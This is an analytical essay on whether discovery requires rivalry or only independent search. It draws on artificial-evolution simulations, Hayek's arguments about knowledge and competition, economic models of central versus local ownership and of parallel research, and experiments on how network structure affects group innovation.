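In the simplest model, 40,000 identical organisms start in the central square of a grid, where each square stands for a niche. Each organism initially has a 5% chance of moving one square per generation. This chance represents its evolvability and occasionally mutates slightly, with increases and decreases equally likely. The population drifts for 3,000 generations at a constant size.

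A lineage whose evolvability stays at 5% moves about 150 times. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so this lineage typically finishes about 12 squares from the centre. A lineage at 8% moves about 240 times and typically finishes about 15 squares out. The more evolvable organisms therefore spread across the outer niches, while the less evolvable ones stay packed near the middle.

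Over 50 runs, the average evolvability of all the organisms did not change significantly, but the average per niche rose. An organism's evolvability and its distance from the starting square had a correlation of 0.735, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A biologist who collected one specimen from each niche might wrongly conclude that selection had favoured evolvability.

The second model adds population growth and limited room. It starts with one organism. Every organism has two offspring, but each niche holds only five organisms, and the model discards any offspring that arrive in a full niche. Survival within a niche is random, so no organism can reliably outcompete another. This time the average evolvability of the *whole population* rose, again over 50 runs, and evolvability correlated with distance from the start at 0.967. Organisms that moved more often were more likely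 to land in an empty niche, where all their offspring had room.

Lehman and Stanley found the same pattern in simulated maze robots. They measured a robot's evolvability by counting the places its mutated copies could reach. When room was limited, evolvability really increased, in runs that averaged about 1.1 million robots in total. Pure drift produced only an apparent increase, even with two million robots in every generation. In a last version, where the robots' networks could keep growing, evolvability rose more when a robot's niche depended on its behaviour than when the program assigned niches at random.

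They conclude that evolution may be less about competition for limited resources than about an accelerating drive towards diversity. The models do not fully support this, because room in a niche is itself a limited resource. An organism that takes the last place leaves none for the next arrival, which is rivalry even though the outcome depends on luck. Evolvable organisms do better only because organisms that stay in their home niche lose offspring to crowding. If every niche had unlimited room, every organism would leave two surviving offspring wherever it lived, and the evolvable ones would multiply no faster than the others.

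The second model shows that evolvability can rise when better performers never replace worse ones, but not that it can rise without scarcity. The increase also requires empty niches, and Lehman and Stanley concede that they would expect none if every niche were full from the start.

Tikhonov and Monasson (2017), in *Innovation rather than improvement*, partly answer the point about scarcity with a model of microbes that live on many scarce resources. They gave each species a random set of resources it could use and introduced new species one at a time. In a simulation with 15 resources, species that had lost out kept coming back, because the mix of species affects which resources are plentiful. If efficiency alone decided survival, a displaced species would never return. With enough diversity, efficiency no longer mattered for survival under some conditions.

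Scarcity therefore doesn't have to lead to a race to be the most efficient, though species in this model still push one another out. The comebacks also depend on Tikhonov and Monasson's assumption that no species disappears completely, because the losers survive elsewhere or as dormant spores. A society that hoped for similar comebacks would have to preserve the knowledge behind its abandoned projects.

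### Where artificial novelty runs out

A closed maze gives robots a limited number of noticeably different places to stop, so novelty search eventually fills it. Doncieux and colleagues found that evolvability stays high long afterwards. As robots gather in one area, other areas become relatively empty and count as new again, so the population keeps moving. When they instead rewarded robots only for going beyond the region already explored, the robots reached the edge and stayed there, and their evolvability fell.

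This only partly answers the worry about bounded spaces. The population can still produce variety, which would be useful if the maze changed, but in the meantime it is returning to places that earlier robots reached. Other researchers have found that novelty search leads to *lower* evolvability than goal-directed search, for instance with walking robots and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suspect that in those cases the populations were too small, or that mutation disrupted the behaviours too easily, but they did not test this.

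Enlarging the space does not solve the problem if the additions are trivial. Lehman and Stanley admit that their maze robots could keep stopping at slightly different points forever, and that this would impress nobody. POET's courses are more interesting, but they contain only five kinds of obstacle feature, each with a maximum value, and the long runs lasted about ten days.

As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated an artificial system that keeps producing interesting novelty indefinitely, with or without rivalry. Results have been discouraging even over short periods. Tierra, an early artificial world in which self-copying programs compete for computing resources, produced parasites and then programs immune to them, but according to Lehman and Stanley it had trouble sustaining novelty. PolyWorld, a simulated ecology, also seemed to slow down.

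Geb, another competitive world, passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution but did not come near the diversity of nature. Packard and colleagues report that when the world's size and the maximum brain size increase together, the complexity of the most complex individuals grows only logarithmically. Each further step in complexity therefore requires multiplying the resources.

Algorithms that seek variety directly also "run out of steam pretty fast", according to O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, an essay on the field that predates POET. Newer systems that use language models to write the variations can draw on far more material, but even the Core War champions changed less in later rounds. Course slides from UT Austin are more optimistic. They list ingredients that already exist, such as large populations and weak selection, and suggest that more computing power could scale them up. No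 experiment has yet confirmed this prediction over a long enough run.

Taylor attributes these failures to researchers paying too much attention to how organisms compete and reproduce, and too little to the worlds they live in. He distinguishes three kinds of novelty, using simulated creatures as examples. *Exploratory* novelty varies what already exists, as when a creature evolves longer limbs. *Expansive* novelty adds a new possibility of a familiar kind, such as walking in a world where creatures had only slithered. *Transformational* novelty introduces a new kind of thing, such as flight in a world where nothing had left the ground. He finds that the standard Darwinian mechanisms, including arms races, account only for exploratory novelty.

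The other two kinds depend on what the world is made of. Physical parts have many properties, so a structure that evolved for one purpose may be useful for another. Evolution on Earth never had to create new possibilities, because the laws of physics and chemistry already contained them. Most simulated worlds contain far fewer possibilities, and if Taylor is right, adding or removing rivals won't make up for that. One of his suggestions is to let programs use resources from outside the simulation. A population of stock-trading programs, for example, could search the internet for sources of data that their designers had never thought of.

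## What did Hayek think competition discovers?

The economist Friedrich Hayek valued competition because it brings facts to light, and he made two arguments for this that are easy to confuse. In 1945 he wrote mainly about facts that people already know but that no central office can collect. By 1968 he was also writing about facts that nobody knows until competitors look for them. He thought firms do this all the time, roughly as a trading program would if it looked for data its designers had never thought of. Better computers might let a central office collect much more of what people already know, but it is less obvious how they would help it discover new facts.

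### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek developed both arguments out of a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not calculate. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no real prices. A planner who could build a bridge from either steel or concrete then cannot tell which would take less away from other things people want. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, describes how Lange's board would watch its warehouses, cutting the price of any good that piled up and raising the price of any that ran short. Many economists thought Lange had won, until the record of the Soviet economy changed their minds.

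### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) objected that the planners' economics ignored the main difficulty, which is that no single mind knows everybody's resources, methods and wants. If one did, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

Most of the knowledge Hayek had in mind was ordinary. Somebody knows that a machine is standing idle, or that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers have half-empty holds to fill. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics. Statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Hayek concluded that decisions depending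 on such knowledge have to be left to the "man on the spot".

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and can learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises and people who use tin start to economise on it, though hardly any of them need to know why it rose. Demand then increases for makers of substitutes and for their suppliers, and the adjustment spreads without anybody surveying the whole economy.

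Some local knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Boettke and colleagues draw on Michael Polanyi, who wrote about how scientific knowledge grows. Some of the best swimmers and cyclists can describe only loosely what their bodies are doing. Polanyi thought that recognising a promising scientific problem is the same kind of skill, like recognising the right jigsaw piece without being able to describe it beforehand.

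Some socialists accept this point and propose letting the people who have the knowledge make the decisions. In Adaman and Devine's plan, which Boettke and colleagues discuss, everyone affected by a decision about what to produce could help make it through a network of meetings. Boettke and colleagues, who defend Mises and Hayek, reply that people cannot voice tacit knowledge in a meeting any more than they can report it to a ministry, and that meetings take a lot of time.

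Hayek conceded that a body of experts might have the best command of *scientific* knowledge, though somebody would have to choose them well. His 1945 argument is therefore much stronger against a planner who runs shops and shipping than against one who funds laboratories, unless scientists' judgement is as tacit as Polanyi believed.

### Facts that nobody knows yet

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) went further and described competition as a way of finding facts that otherwise "would remain unknown or at least would not be used". He argued that it would be absurd to hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if everyone knew beforehand who would win. Yet economists' standard model, perfect competition, assumes that everyone already knows the relevant facts, which would make competition a wasteful way of adjusting to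 them. Hayek thought competition was worth having only because its results are unpredictable, and he accepted that it does good by disappointing some people's expectations.

These facts include which things are goods at all. Suppose a baker wonders whether people would buy soup outside a railway station at seven in the morning. Nobody knows, not even the commuters, because nobody has ever offered them soup there at that hour. She can find out by setting up a stall. If commuters buy the soup, the town has a new good that other people can copy. If they don't, she loses her savings, and everyone else learns that her soup didn't sell there.

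The economist Israel Kirzner (*The Economic Calculation Debate*) argues that Hayek's 1945 essay did not separate two things that prices do. Once the price of tin has settled, it passes on what some people already know. But when a good sells at two prices in different parts of a market, somebody is making a mistake, and anyone who notices can profit by buying low and selling high. The price difference then leads people to information they had missed. Kirzner sees signs of both ideas in Hayek's work of the 1940s, but doubts that Hayek ever distinguished them as sharply as his followers do now.

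Hayek's 1968 lecture includes all three ingredients of competition: independent search, rivalry and the threat of replacement. Discovery depends on independent search. A few people must be free to experiment, and Hayek warned that the process fails if the majority can stop them. Rivalry and the threat of replacement mainly spread what the experimenters find. A seller who ignores an improvement loses income to those who adopt it, and Hayek called this "a kind of impersonal coercion" that changes behaviour in ways no instructions could. Without that pressure, a society with many experimenters might still discover a great deal but adopt little of it.

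Hayek thought competition mattered most where the most remained to be discovered, which he took to mean poorer countries. In a highly developed society, where people already know most of the techniques, he thought the hope of predicting and controlling development was mostly false but perhaps not completely absurd. This is a problem for anyone who uses Hayek to argue about a rich and distant future, unless such a future still has much left to discover.

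### Better computers

By the end of his life, Lange thought computers had settled the matter. In a chapter published in 1967, after his death, he proposed solving the economy's equations on an electronic computer, which he said would take less than a second. He wrote that the market could be seen as a computing device from before the electronic age.

This has turned out to be a fairly good answer to the 1945 argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe how in 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite. Staff there could watch sales of each product as they happened, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to capture tacit knowledge too. A system trained on recordings and transcripts of experts at work can pick up habits that the experts could not have written down.

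Hayek's 1968 argument is harder to answer in this way. Until the baker opens her stall, there are no sales of early-morning soup to record, and a survey of commuters would collect guesses. Goldstein and Salib distinguish between *aggregating* information and *eliciting* it. They accept that computers can aggregate far more than a human planner could. But workers and consumers also have information they cannot articulate, and a market elicits it by letting them choose among products at various prices. On a stronger view, which Goldstein and Salib trace to the 1968 lecture, the information may not exist until somebody makes the choice. In that case, even a machine that could read every commuter's mind would find no opinion about soup at that price, because the commuters would not have formed one.

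A computer could still try to predict what they would choose. Samothrakis argues that machine learning could forecast demand because people share most of their basic needs and change their habits slowly. Boettke and colleagues reply that people have wanted to communicate for decades, but that knowing this would not have helped a forecaster much in predicting demand once the iPhone replaced the landline. Forecasts based on past purchases should work best for goods that people have already bought. A good enough system might sometimes predict correctly from sales of coffee and porridge that soup would sell, but the more unusual the product, the less relevant data it would have.

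Hayek himself granted in the lecture that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available at one central point and fed into a computer. He thought this an unfair standard because nobody knew how to meet it, and he wanted to compare the market only with available methods. The concession did little harm to his argument in 1968, but it does more as the available methods improve.

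Even if no computer can replace trying things out, eliciting information from customers doesn't require rival sellers, which also limits what the 1968 argument establishes. A planner could set up its own soup stalls, charge different prices and see what happened, and customers would reveal their preferences as readily to a public stall as to a private one. But with a single planner, a stall that it thought too silly to open might never be tried.

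### Can anyone test the theory?

Hayek claimed that nobody can verify his theory of competition in the cases that matter. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an economist would have to know what there was to discover, and anyone who knew that would not need competition to discover it. An experimenter could build an artificial market and hide facts in it, but Hayek expected the results to be of little interest. That leaves comparisons between whole societies, and he thought the history of civilisation strongly supported the view that those using competition did better. He added that science is in the same position, because people trust its methods because they have worked better than the alternatives, but cannot prove their advantages scientifically.

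Hayek is right that nobody can say what share of all possible discoveries a market has made. But we can compare two methods without knowing that share. Hillis had no list of every possible sorting network, but he could still see that he got a better one when the tests evolved too. Economists can compare industries, regions and firms in a similar way. Hayek comes close to this later in the same lecture, when he says he knows of no studies of whether flexible wages go with faster growth and predicts that such studies would find a high positive correlation.

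Whole societies are also very hard to compare, because there are few of them and they differ in laws, schooling, wealth and much else. Those that rely on competition usually have independent search, rivalry and replacement together, so their success doesn't show which of the three caused it. Hayek points out that even the growth rate is an unreliable guide. A country that has wasted its opportunities for decades can grow quickly once it starts to use them, so fast growth is often a sign of bad policies in the past. His point is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A defender of markets could attribute a planned economy's fast growth to catching up, and a rich market economy's slow growth to having less to catch up on.

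Hayek's remaining argument is mostly a reason to hesitate before abolishing competition. A planner cannot show that its laboratories are finding everything that competing ones would have found, because nobody can list the missing discoveries. But nobody can list the discoveries that competitive economies have missed either, so this is not evidence that a unified world would discover less. Hayek's own method cannot provide such evidence, since no society has ever been a unified world.

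### New technology and its costs

Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues that Hayek left out the most important thing competition discovers, which is new products and methods. Hayek's lecture is mostly about what Witt calls situational knowledge, meaning knowledge of which plans will work given what is scarce at the moment. Firms also compete by inventing, and Witt thinks this may matter more in the long run. Hayek says in the lecture that he will not examine how competition affects technical progress.

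Witt has found a serious gap for anyone who wants to use Hayek's lecture to defend open-ended innovation. Hayek explains how a society learns which new things are worth having once somebody has made them, but he does not show that competition leads people to make more of them. Witt's criticism may still be a little unfair, because a good that nobody has yet thought of selling is more than a fact about present scarcity.

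According to Witt, new technology also changes how competition affects a market. Hayek compared price competition to negative feedback, which is how a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. But as competition reduces profits, some firms look for inventions that will restore them. A successful invention creates new profits, imitators follow, and older products and skills lose their value. For a time, the change reinforces itself instead of settling down.

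The unpredictability that Hayek valued therefore harms some people, and nobody can insure against an invention that does not exist yet. Witt suggests that this is partly why voters in many democracies support payments to people who lose their jobs. Hayek, by contrast, saw demands for "social justice" as attempts by particular groups to protect their position.

Other harms fall on people who had nothing to do with the product. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale as a cheap ingredient in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and hair spray for years before scientists discovered that the chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. A government cannot tax or ban a harm it cannot foresee, except by restricting innovation in general. Witt sees a dilemma for liberals, who want to protect both the inventor's freedom and everyone else's freedom from damage.

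Witt accepts that competition greatly increases growth, and none of this suggests that competition produces too little innovation. A planner who introduced the same chemicals would have known no more about the ozone layer than the manufacturers did. But a planner could decide to introduce new things slowly, which is harder for a firm that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway.

### A headquarters and two managers

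Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn the 1945 argument into a model to find when central control does better. In the model, a headquarters works with two local managers, each running, say, a café in a chain. Either the headquarters or the manager can own each café. The three parties first agree on who owns what. Each then chooses how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and afterwards they divide the proceeds. Each party bears the whole burden of its own effort but receives only part of what it brings in, so it tends to do too little. A good ownership arrangement makes effort more rewarding.

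Two numbers determine how rewarding it is for the managers. The *coordination multiplier* $\lambda$ is how many times as productive effort becomes when the headquarters directs both cafés together, so $\lambda=1$ means no gain. *Local autonomy* $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, is the share of their effort's value that managers could still produce without the headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule that gives each party the average amount it would add by joining the business if they all joined in random order. A given manager joins last a third of the time, and joins after the headquarters but before the other manager a sixth of the time. In the remaining half of cases, the manager joins before the headquarters and adds only what one person can produce alone, because the two managers cannot do business together without the headquarters.

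Let $V$ be what a little extra effort adds when all three parties work together, and $v$ what it adds when the manager and the headquarters have only that manager's café. The manager's reward for the extra effort is

$$\text{central ownership: } \tfrac13V+\tfrac16\lambda v \qquad\qquad \text{local ownership: } \tfrac13V+\tfrac16v+\tfrac12\alpha v.$$

Under central ownership, a manager without the headquarters has no café and produces nothing, so the term with $\alpha$ disappears. But a manager who joins the headquarters gets the benefit of both cafés, which multiplies $v$ by $\lambda$. Central ownership gives the manager the larger reward when $\lambda/6 > 1/6+\alpha/2$, or

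$$\lambda>1+3\alpha.$$

Owning the cafés never weakens the headquarters' own incentives, so central ownership produces more overall whenever this condition holds. If $\alpha=0.2$, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make effort more than 60% more productive. If $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold rises to 2.5. A chain in which coordination doubles the value of effort would meet the condition with the less independent managers but not with the more independent ones. Even when the condition fails, central ownership can still produce more if the headquarters' own effort matters enough.

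The result reverses when local knowledge cannot be transferred. If a café is worthless without its own manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, one manager and the headquarters gain nothing from also having the other café, because the person who knows how to run it isn't there. The multiplier no longer applies, and the manager's reward under central ownership falls to $V/3+v/6$. Local ownership gives the manager the same amount plus half of what the effort would add if the manager worked alone. The headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership is always better. Hayek reached this conclusion in 1945.

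Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make local knowledge transferable, which would bring back the condition $\lambda>1+3\alpha$. They also model the limits of a single mind. With $N$ similar managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only $K$ cafés, central ownership is better if

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With a hundred cafés and $\alpha=0.2$, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can follow half of them and about 1.2 if it can follow them all. Better computers raise $K$, which makes central ownership easier to justify.

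### Which way the knowledge moves

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move power away from the centre. A café chain's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while a manual may already spell out many local decisions. If AI makes the headquarters' knowledge transferable, the café manager may no longer need a headquarters. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams working without it.

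Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards, but they think central control would still be more attractive where coordination matters a great deal and managers can do little alone. However, Goldfarb points to online marketplaces such as Amazon's and Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and data analysis to huge numbers of small sellers who make their own business decisions. In the model, the full gain from coordination comes only when the headquarters owns the cafés. If a platform can provide much of that gain without owning the businesses, a high $\lambda$ is a weaker reason for central ownership.

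Goldfarb's argument depends on AI spreading widely, as computers and the internet did. But wide access would not guarantee independent search. The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate, worries that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same model. Thousands of separately owned firms in a market might then all take the same advice.

### Known goods and new ones

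In the model, the cafés and the values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are given from the start. Managers can discover things about their neighbourhoods, but nothing they learn adds a new kind of business or changes the value of coordination. Ownership affects how much effort people make, but not what they try. The managers also never compete for customers, and neither can take over the other's café.

This makes the model a good test of the 1945 argument but a poor test of the 1968 one. It shows how a headquarters might come to run existing cafés better than their managers could, but it cannot show whether the headquarters would have thought of selling soup at the station or let the baker try.

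The business history that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe has the same limitation. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. The system made good use of information about products the company already sold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. This is consistent with growing advantages for central control, but it doesn't show whether customers now see more new products or fewer.

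AI may also discover things itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of protein structure prediction, which involves patterns that no person could have worked out by hand. A central authority with such a system could learn much about what is technically possible without any market. It would still have to find out what people wanted, and Boettke and colleagues argue that an invention creates wealth only if it is wanted as well as technically possible.

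Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may have an advantage in times of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when it helps to react quickly to local information. They present this as a complication in the move towards a more centralised economy. But if innovation never ends, the conditions that favour local decisions will persist.

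## Does discovery need rivals, or only independent searchers?

If a planner thinks a soup stall is too silly to open, the obvious remedy is to let several people decide independently, each with enough money to try what the others would refuse. These people don't have to be rivals, and neither do chemists with guaranteed incomes. Some of the benefits of competition may therefore come simply from having several independent searchers, and rivalry between them could add to those benefits or reduce them.

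### Parallel research

Suppose a disease has five possible treatments. Each has a 20% chance of working, and the failure of one is no evidence about the others. If five laboratories each develop a different treatment, the chance that all of them fail is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one success. With $n$ independent approaches that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance is

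$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If all five laboratories develop the same treatment, it works for all of them or for none, so the chance of success stays at 20%. This costs as much as developing five different treatments.

Most real cases fall in between. The five treatments might all depend on one theory of the disease, which has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each treatment has a 40% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them works. Each treatment still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67% to 46%. Researchers who had the same teachers, or who all consult the same AI system, may share assumptions like this without noticing.

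Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he judged the case for parallel research clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design would be best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. He published the analysis as an article in 1961, and warned that his model was much too crude to give reliable numbers.

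Cost matters because each extra approach adds less than the one before. If each approach independently has probability $p$ of succeeding, the $n$th raises the overall chance of success by $p(1-p)^{n-1}$. Suppose a cure is worth $100 million, and each attempt costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. A fourth approach is just worth funding because it adds about 10 percentage points, but a fifth is not because it adds only about 8. If the cure is worth $1 billion, 14 approaches are worth funding, but only five would be if each had a 60% chance of success.

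A patient planner could save money by trying the treatments one at a time and stopping at the first success. The chance of success is still 67%, and the planner would try an average of 3.4 treatments instead of five, but the search may take five times as long. A power that fears its rivals can't wait that long. A world authority without rivals often could, so it might make the same discoveries later while spending less on research. But it might also lose interest after three failures, and there would be no other funder to continue.

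Developing several designs in parallel does not require rival laboratories. According to *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, it may even make sense to develop several systems completely, test them all and give the production contract to the best. Private firms building the prototypes would be rivals for the contract, but the buyer could instead order them from its own laboratories and promise everyone a job afterwards. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of producing the same material under one authority.

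### When rivals crowd together

Rivalry can also reduce the number of approaches tried. For example, two teams might each choose between two approaches to the same problem. Approach A has a 40% chance of working and approach B has a 20% chance, independently of each other. Teams on the same approach succeed or fail together, and successful teams split a prize equally.

If both teams choose A, each can expect 20% of the prize. A team that moves to B wins the whole prize when B works and A fails, which happens 12% of the time, and half of it when both work, which happens 8% of the time. It can therefore expect only 16% of the prize. The expected shares for one team are:

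| This team's choice | Other team chooses A | Other team chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 36% |
| B | 16% | 10% |

Approach A is the better choice for each team whatever the other does, so both choose it, and the chance that anyone solves the problem is 40%. A planner who assigned one team to each approach would raise that chance to 52%.

This result depends on how much less likely B is to succeed than A. If B had a 30% chance, a team that moved to it would expect 24% of the prize, so the rivals would split up without coordination. In general, if A succeeds with probability $p$, two rivals separate when B's chance is above $p/(2-p)$, which is 25% in this example. Adding a third team would also change the outcome. Three teams on A would each expect 13.3% of the prize, while one that moved to B would expect 14.7%. One team would therefore try B, raising the chance of success to 52%, though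 a planner could reach the same chance with two teams.

Removing the prize might not lead teams to try different approaches. Two teams that wanted the problem solved, no matter by whom, would split up, because a second team on A adds nothing. But scientists often want to work on the approach most likely to succeed, and two such teams would both choose A without a prize. They would do so even if B's chance of success were 30%. Rivals would split up in that case, because having to share a prize gives them a reason to look for less crowded approaches.

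In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) study a similar question across a whole economy, where researchers choose among many problems of different value. They find that a competitive market puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns. Their example is the dot-com bubble, which many people thought had drawn too much innovation into internet startups.

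The waste can be severe. Suppose ten researchers can each work on a famous problem or on routine ones. The famous problem is worth 6, one person is enough to solve it, and everyone who works on it has an equal chance of solving it first. Routine problems are plentiful and worth 1 each. Researchers keep joining the famous problem until six are working on it, when each can expect 1, the same as from routine work. Together the ten produce 6 from the famous problem and 4 from routine ones, for a total of 10, which is what they would have produced without the famous problem. A planner would assign one person to the famous problem and nine to routine work, for a total of 15.

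Hopenhayn and Squintani find the same thing in their model. The total value of research in the competitive market is only what it would be if everybody worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves.

Summarising an earlier version, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) separated three causes. Innovators take returns from one another and duplicate one another's costs, both of which economists already knew from models of a single innovation. The third cause, which was new, is that the market does not account for the future value of an unsolved problem. A researcher who leaves a good problem for next year will probably lose it to somebody else, so researchers take up good problems too soon. A planner can leave some of them for later, so it always has a better stock of open problems to choose from.

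In the model in *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), firms make different mistakes. They race towards easy projects that are less valuable, and they also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the benefits. The two models differ on whether rivals pursue the most valuable problems or the easiest ones, but in both, rivals go where their own rewards are highest, which is often not where society would benefit most.

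These results offer only limited support for planning, because the planner in such models knows what each problem is worth. Bryan and Lemus conclude that to correct the direction of research, a policy must account for inventions that firms could have discovered but didn't. Patents and prizes that ignore those inventions may fail, but as Hayek argued, nobody can list them.

A planner's advantage in the two-team example also depends on judging B correctly. If the planner wrongly thinks B is hopeless, it will put both teams on A and get the same 40% as the rivals. Two teams that disagree about which approach is better will reach 52% without any planning.

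### Who can approve an idea

Disagreement is also useful when people decide which ideas to fund. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level. In a *polyarchy*, any one of several people can approve a project alone.

Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 ideas are good. A screener approves 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones, and different screeners make their mistakes independently. Four rules then give these results:

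| Rule | Good ideas funded, out of 100 | Bad ideas funded, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two screeners must approve | 49 | 81 |
| One screener decides | 70 | 270 |
| Two out of three must approve | 78 | 194 |
| Either of two screeners can approve | 91 | 459 |

A funder that lets either screener approve an idea funds 42 more good ideas than one that requires both to approve, but also 378 more bad ones. Requiring only one approval is the better rule if a good idea gains more than nine times what a bad one loses. That is quite plausible for research, because a failed project usually costs no more than its budget, while people can use the results of a successful one for centuries.

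A committee of three that decides by majority is harder to beat. Letting either of two people approve an idea funds about 13 more good ideas than the committee does, and about 265 more bad ones. To make up for the extra bad ideas, a good idea has to gain 21 times what a bad one loses. However, the committee also has to pay for a third opinion on every idea. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree.

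The calculation changes when a bad idea can do great harm. If one approval is enough to put a dangerous chemical into every refrigerator, a single screener's mistake can cause that harm. A world of independent powers works like a polyarchy in this respect too, because any one power can go ahead with something all the others rejected.

A planner could adopt the either-approves rule, even though *The Architecture of Economic Systems* describes polyarchies, which use that rule, as decentralised and hierarchies, which use the stricter one, as centralised. The planner could set up several funding agencies, each with its own budget, and let anyone whom one agency rejects apply to the next.

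Academic journals already give authors this second chance, because one journal can publish a paper that others have rejected. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, journals rejected George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" several times before one published it. The paper introduced the idea of asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other, and Akerlof later won a Nobel Prize for this and other work.

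The planner would find it hard to keep the agencies independent. If they hired similar people and all wanted to please the same minister, they might approve the same 70 good ideas and 270 bad ones, and the extra agencies would be useless. To stay independent, they would also need permission to keep funding projects the planner considered foolish. A planner can always withdraw that permission, but it is much harder to close another country's funding agency.

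### Groups that copy

Searchers also lose their independence when they learn from one another, but if they are kept apart, they can't build on each other's discoveries.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated this trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. A hundred agents worked on the same problem, which had many fairly good solutions and a few excellent ones. At each step, an agent looked at the solutions of the agents it was linked to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise, it made a small change to its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

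When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly and then stopped improving, because all the agents soon held the same mediocre solution. When each could see only a few neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so other agents had time to develop different ones and the group did better in the long run.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) got the opposite result with people. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, they ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 looked for the best-paying spot on a map. Players who shared information did better on average than those who searched alone. Groups also did better when their networks spread information quickly, although Mason and Watts had chosen a kind of problem that seemed to favour slow networks.

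Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a game that was more like the history of technology, where inventions build on earlier ones. They put 144 students in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients gave 56 possible remedies, each of which earned a score.

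Two of the 56 also unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Combinations that used A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those that used B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. Each line gave better and better remedies, but to go beyond A3 or B3, players had to combine the two.

In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw one another's results after every turn. Derex and Boyd divided each of the other groups into three pairs. For the first 36 turns, the members of a pair saw only each other's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three turns and then went home. The two kinds of group did very differently:

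| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Discovered B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Discovered both | 0% | 58.3% |

Every group that found both ingredients combined them, but the fully connected groups had usually abandoned one of the lines early. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so once someone had found A1, the others generally followed. By the time they had A2, a beginner's remedy from the other line scored too little to be worth trying. On average, the fully connected groups stopped improving their remedies after only 35 turns.

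The students in this game were not rivals, because Derex and Boyd paid them for their own scores and one player's gain did not reduce the others' pay. The players still crowded into one line, much as the two teams crowded into approach A. Copying made sense for each player because it raised their score, but it left nobody to develop the other line. Removing rivalry won't produce variety if searchers still gain by following whoever is ahead.

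Separating the players did not guarantee variety either. Five of the 12 partly connected groups failed to find both ingredients. In three of these groups, all three pairs happened to develop the same line. In the other two, the pairs began on different lines, but the trailing pairs switched to the more successful line when they made contact.

The experimenters kept the pairs apart and decided when they would meet, so a central authority can create independent search and then combine the results. It would need some patience, however, because the fully connected groups scored higher in the first half of the game. A planner who compared the groups at turn 30 would probably have ended the separation and lost the discoveries that came later.

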